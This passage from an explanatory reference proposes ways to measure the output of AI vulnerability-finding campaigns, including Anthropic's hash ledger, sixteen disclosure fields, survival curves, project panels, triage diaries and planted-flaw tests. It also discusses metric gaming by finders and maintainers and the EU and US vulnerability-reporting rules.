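A match doesn't prove the date printed in the ledger. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic warns that it can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it. If an entry dated 3 October first appeared in the update of 2 November, the public evidence proves only that the file existed by 2 November. Anthropic could fix this with little effort, and without revealing anything about the flaws, by computing one hash of the whole ledger every day and having an independent timestamping service sign it.

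The ledger is most useful for exposing later changes. Each file records the severity ratings as they stood when Anthropic computed the hash, so the company can't secretly lower an exaggerated rating after a maintainer disagrees. This doesn't help if the rating was still blank then.

A matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real, that an AI found it, that nobody else found it earlier, or that the ledger is complete. In November the ledger had 7,349 entries, for findings that Anthropic had reported or planned to report, while the company had 37,966 candidates. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had left out an embarrassing finding. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, outsiders can't check that entry either, because they see only its hash and a date.

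Hashes don't prevent bookkeeping errors either. In September, Garrity counted 82 CVE records in the main ledger but only 70 in Anthropic's separate CVE list. For GitHub advisories, the counts were 77 and 49.

### Sixteen fields for every campaign

Pesoli and colleagues propose that anyone who runs an AI bug-finding campaign should publish 16 facts about it. They argue that a count of candidates shows what a system can do but not whether it was worth the money, and that a count of confirmed flaws leaves out the failed searches and the maintainers' time. Finders could publish totals for a whole campaign without revealing exploits or private prompts. The ratings in the table are a rough judgment based on the large campaigns of 2026.

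| Field | Published? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw candidates | often | 37,966 from Anthropic |
| Candidates without duplicates | sometimes | Anthropic marked 1,654 ledger entries as duplicates, most of them months later |
| Reports submitted | often | 99 in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot |
| Findings accepted | sometimes | 22 of the 112 Firefox reports |
| Precision, or reports reviewed per accepted finding | sometimes | about five per vulnerability for Firefox |
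| Severity | often | up to three ratings per finding in Anthropic's ledger |
| Exploitability | sometimes | 948 Linux vulnerabilities with working exploits |
| Evidence, such as a test that triggers the flaw | sometimes | Anthropic's files, after disclosure |
| Hours spent on validation | rarely | about two days per project in the pilot |
| Hours spent on assessing impact | almost never | – |
| Hours of maintainer review | almost never | estimates from 30 minutes to days |
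| Status of patch and tests | partly | 629 patches from Anthropic's reports, with nothing about tests |
| Time to first useful finding | rarely | Kim and colleagues' Windows data |
| Number of runs and cost of failures | rarely | 1,000 OpenBSD runs for under $20,000 |
| Work spent building the harness | almost never | – |
| Computing cost | sometimes | $1.2 million for OpenAI's Linux search |

Finders mostly publish what their own systems count automatically. They can't publish the hours spent on maintainer review, because other people do that work and rarely record their time. Without those hours, nobody can calculate accepted fixes per maintainer-hour.

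The 16 fields describe one campaign, so they leave out much of what happens afterwards. A finder would also need to publish the date of each report and each fixed release, and later whether the fix held. Whether users install the fixes has to be measured with separate data, because finders and maintainers usually can't see it.

### Counting the cases that are still open

Suppose a finder sends maintainers 100 reports of confirmed flaws. The maintainers have fixed 20 of them, in a median of 14 days, and 80 are still open. The 14-day median describes only the 20 that were fixed. The average repair times from HackerOne and Anthropic have the same problem.

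Leaving out the open cases throws away information, because a flaw that has been open for 90 days is known to take more than 90 days to fix. A survival curve uses that information. Medical researchers use the same method when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. At each time when maintainers fix something, the analyst divides the number of fixes, *d*, by the number of flaws that are still open and have been followed for that long, *n*. The estimated share still open after time *t* is

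*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …,

with one term for each time up to *t* at which a fix arrived.

In this invented example, maintainers fix six flaws on day 5, eight on day 14 and six on day 40. Another 80 flaws are still open. The finder reported 40 of them only 10 days ago, 20 of them 30 days ago and 20 of them 90 days ago.

| Day | Open and followed this long | Fixed that day | Estimated share of all flaws still open |
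|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 6 | 94% |
| 14 | 54 | 8 | 80% |
| 40 | 26 | 6 | 62% |

The 40 newest open reports count on day 5 but not on day 14, because their status on day 14 isn't known yet. The curve ends with 62% of flaws still open after 90 days, so maintainers fix an estimated 38% within that time. The median time to fix is longer than 90 days and should be reported as "not yet reached". Few flaws have been followed for long, so the share still open at 90 days could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%.

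If all 80 open flaws had been waiting for 90 days, the share fixed would be only 20%. The headline figures of 20 fixed, 80 open and a median of 14 days would be the same in both cases. A finder therefore has to publish the ages of open flaws as well as their number.

The method assumes that new reports will be handled like older ones. This fails if a project is getting more overloaded, so analysts should draw a separate curve for each quarter's reports. A report closed as a false alarm will never be fixed, so treating it as "still waiting" would inflate the estimated share of fixes. It is safer to start with confirmed vulnerabilities and count "won't fix" as a separate outcome.

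Anthropic's ledger doesn't quite give outsiders enough information to draw this curve. Anthropic says that an entry whose disclosure window is still open shows when Claude discovered the flaw, but not when Anthropic sent the report. Some findings wait months for Anthropic's reviewers, and a curve that starts at discovery would count that wait as the maintainers' delay. Anthropic could fix this by publishing the date of each report, which wouldn't identify the project.

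### A panel of projects

Most available figures come from projects and companies that chose to publish them. Curl and Mozilla are unusually open and capable, so their experience may not be typical. A panel study would instead follow a random sample of projects.

The researchers could start with a list of open-source packages that many other programs depend on. They would group the packages by number of active maintainers (one or two, three to ten, or more than ten) and by whether anyone is paid to maintain them, then draw 20 from each of the six groups, for a total of 120. Every month for two years, they would record how many reports arrived, how many proved valid, how many fixes reached a release and how many valid reports were still open. They would need to weight the overall results because small unpaid projects are much more common than large funded ones.

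A sample of 120 projects could estimate the share with growing backlogs to within about nine percentage points, before weighting. The margin for a single group of 20 would be about 22 points, so the sample could detect only large differences between groups.

The panel also needs a control group to show how additional reports affect a project. Maintainers who sign up for AI scanning probably have more time to spare than those who don't, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. The researchers could offer every project in the panel a free scan and choose each project's starting month at random. Projects still waiting would serve as controls. The wait should be no more than a few months, and the researchers should tell waiting projects about any flaw they learn of in the meantime.

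Projects may drop out because they are overloaded, which makes dropout a bigger problem here than in most surveys. The researchers should record why each project left and keep following its public code.

If maintainers spend two hours a month on the study at $100 an hour, their time would cost $576,000 over two years. Two research staff at $150,000 a year each would cost another $600,000. The total, about $1.18 million, is slightly less than OpenAI spent on model fees for its search of the Linux kernel.

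### Time diaries for triage staff

Maintainers could keep short diaries to replace the rough estimates of how long it takes to check a report. For one week each quarter, they would write one line for each report they worked on, recording the minutes spent, the kind of work, and whether the report proved valid. They should record checking, patching and correspondence separately, because different tools help with each.

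The researchers should pick the weeks at random, so that people don't choose quiet ones. They can compare the entries with the times of comments and code changes to see how much people forget to record. The busiest people will still skip days, which makes the average too low, so the researchers should follow up briefly to ask what they were doing on those days. They should report the mean as well as the median, because a few reports that take days to handle can take more time than all the quick ones together.

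If 60 people each spent ten minutes a day on the diary for 20 working days, they would use 200 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $20,000, which is a small amount for a measure that campaigns almost never publish.

The main ethical risk is surveillance. An employer could use the diaries to rank staff, and a volunteer's records might reveal how much of their free time a project takes. Only the researchers should see individual entries. Participants should be paid and free to stop at any time, particularly since the study takes time from people who are already short of it.

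### Planted flaws in private copies

To measure what a tool or a reviewer misses, researchers can plant known flaws in a private copy of a program and see which ones it or they find. Records of reports are not enough because they don't include flaws that everyone missed.

Engineers would plant 100 flaws in a copy of the project's code, modelled on mistakes the project has made before. The flaws should be newly written, because an AI model may have learned about the old ones in training. The copy also needs harmless changes of similar size, so that a tool can't succeed just by spotting recent edits. Running the tool on a second copy without planted flaws would show how many false alarms it raises. If a tool found 75 of the 100 flaws, its true detection rate for flaws like these would probably be between 66% and 82%. Its rate for natural flaws could be lower, since people may plant mistakes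 that are easier to recognise.

The researchers can use the same planted flaws to test whether triage closes valid reports by mistake. They would write one accurate report for each of the 100 flaws and mix these with 300 invalid reports, roughly the proportion that HackerOne receives. Reviewers would see the private copy but not know which reports were valid. If they closed nine valid reports, the estimated rate of mistaken closures would be 9%, with a plausible range of 5% to 16%. Running the test on both people and an AI system would show whether handing triage to the AI loses more valid reports.

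At $100 an hour, writing the flaws would cost $80,000 if each takes a day. Having a second engineer spend two hours checking each flaw would add $20,000, and spending an hour triaging each of the 400 reports would add $40,000. The total would be $140,000, plus model fees.

Project leaders and reviewers must consent to the test in advance, though they needn't know which reports are false. In 2021 a senior Linux developer banned contributions from the University of Minnesota, whose researchers had earlier sent kernel maintainers deliberately flawed patches without telling them. The researchers running the test must keep the flawed copy out of public repositories and package registries, and should delete it afterwards. For a volunteer project, the test should be separate, paid work, because test reports in the real queue would delay real repairs.

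### How people could game the measures

Once money or reputation depends on a measure, people have a reason to improve the figure without improving security. A finder can split one flaw into five reports, and a maintainer can fix 20 trivial flaws and leave the dangerous one. Counting underlying mistakes instead of reports makes the first trick harder. Listing high-severity flaws separately, with the age of the oldest open one, makes it harder to hide a dangerous flaw behind many trivial fixes.

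Quiet withdrawals are harder to notice. Suppose a finder sends 100 reports, of which 60 are valid. If the finder withdraws 30 of the 40 invalid ones before anyone judges them, precision appears to rise from 60% to 86%. Counting withdrawn reports in the total keeps it at 60%. The finder should also give a reason for each withdrawal, since some are only corrections.

A simple accounting rule would catch many other tricks. For any period,

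open at start + new reports = fixed + rejected + duplicates + withdrawn + open at end.

Anthropic's ledger passed a test of this kind in September, when the numbers Garrity listed for each status added up to the total of 2,736 entries. The ledger was therefore internally consistent, even though its patch figures differed from the dashboard's.

Policy changes made in good faith, such as curl's stricter treatment of far-fetched cases, can distort a measure as much as cheating can. A project could measure this effect by having someone reassess a sample of old reports each year under the current rules, without seeing the original decisions.

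### Confidentiality and collectors

Detailed figures can help attackers. If a small project reports one critical flaw that has been open for 60 days, attackers know to search that project for it. The collector should publish totals only for groups of perhaps ten or more projects, and release details about a single project only after it has fixed the flaws. Groups must stay the same from month to month, or a reader could identify a new member's flaws by subtracting one month's total from the next.

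HackerOne sees every report on its platform, and GitHub can link private reports to fixes and advisories, but both sell products to deal with the backlog. A university or an open-source foundation would be a better publisher. Finders, platforms and projects could send it their records under a confidentiality agreement, and its staff could check a random sample against the original reports. A foundation that raises money for maintainers has some interest in showing that they are overloaded, so it should also publish its methods.

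### What governments require

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws in their products and severe security incidents. The duty covers products already on the market, and national authorities enforce it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the flaw or incident and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. For an exploited flaw, the page says the final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available.

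These reports could become the best official record of how quickly manufacturers fix flaws under attack. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists the form's fields. The system automatically records the time of each report, and the final report must give the flaw's severity, its impact and the date the fix became available. No field records when the manufacturer first learned of the flaw. Adding that date would show how many exploited flaws were already in a manufacturer's backlog.

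The form covers only flaws that attackers have used, so it can't be used to measure the whole backlog. Voluntary reporting of other flaws will come in a later phase. Manufacturers send their reports to ENISA and national response teams, not to the public. ENISA will publish trends every two years, with the first report due by September 2028. Manufacturers have to fill in a web form for every event because their software can't submit reports to the platform directly, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). Open-source software stewards, which include foundations that support such projects, will have the same reporting duty from 11 December 2027.

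The main US scheme, Gold Eagle, is voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed on 2 June, told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning for flaws, validate the findings and help distribute patches. The clearinghouse began in July and does not require reporting, according to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. The White House has not named the participating companies. Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* notes that the announcement also left out how the programme will choose software to test and how long its findings will stay private.

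*White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that one aim of Gold Eagle is to stop several organisations from scanning for the same flaws. Avoiding duplicate scans saves effort but removes the overlap that researchers need to estimate how many flaws remain. The clearinghouse could keep some overlap by having two organisations independently scan a small random sample of programs.

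The US is also preparing a rule that would make reporting attacks mandatory. Under the rule, which implements a 2022 law known as CIRCIA, many operators of critical infrastructure would have to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The rule was still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected start date. The reports could help show which flaws attackers use, but not how many known flaws are waiting for a fix.

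### Eight indicators

The table combines these sources into eight indicators. The selection is this reference's own, and so are the readings in the last column.

The last two indicators deserve the most weight because they are closest to actual harm. The ratio of arrivals to repairs needs the most caution because a temporary cleanup of old flaws can push it above 1 for many months. A single bad reading is therefore weak evidence that defenders are falling behind, but the evidence would be strong if several indicators worsened together for a year across a representative panel.

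| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator | Source | Main distortion | Reading that would show defenders falling behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted reports | reports accepted as new vulnerabilities | all reports judged or withdrawn | public labels, finders' ledgers | projects change what they call a vulnerability | falls while each report takes as long to check as before |
| Effort per fix | maintainer hours spent on all reports | accepted fixes | time diaries | the busiest people skip entries | rises for several quarters |
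| Arrivals per repair | newly confirmed vulnerabilities | confirmed vulnerabilities fixed in the same period | project panel, bounty platforms | split reports and trivial fixes | stays above 1 for more than a year |
| Fixed within 90 days | high-severity flaws fixed by day 90, estimated from a survival curve | all confirmed high-severity flaws, including open ones | project panel, ledgers with report dates | inflated severity ratings | falls from each quarter's reports to the next |
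| Failed fixes | fixes reopened within 90 days | all fixes at least 90 days old | code changes, advisories | nobody tries to break the patch | rises as the number of fixes grows |
| Repeat finds | open flaws that a second searcher finds independently | all known open flaws in the code that the second searcher examined | deliberately duplicated scans | searchers use similar tools | rises while repairs get no faster |
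| Installed fixes | reachable systems with the fix 30 days after its release | all reachable systems that had the flaw | voluntary update data, internet scans | some devices never appear in the data | falls, or stays level while exploits arrive sooner |
| Attacks from the backlog | exploited flaws that someone had already reported privately | all newly exploited flaws | ledgers, lists of exploited flaws, EU reports if they add a date | many attacks go unseen | rises |
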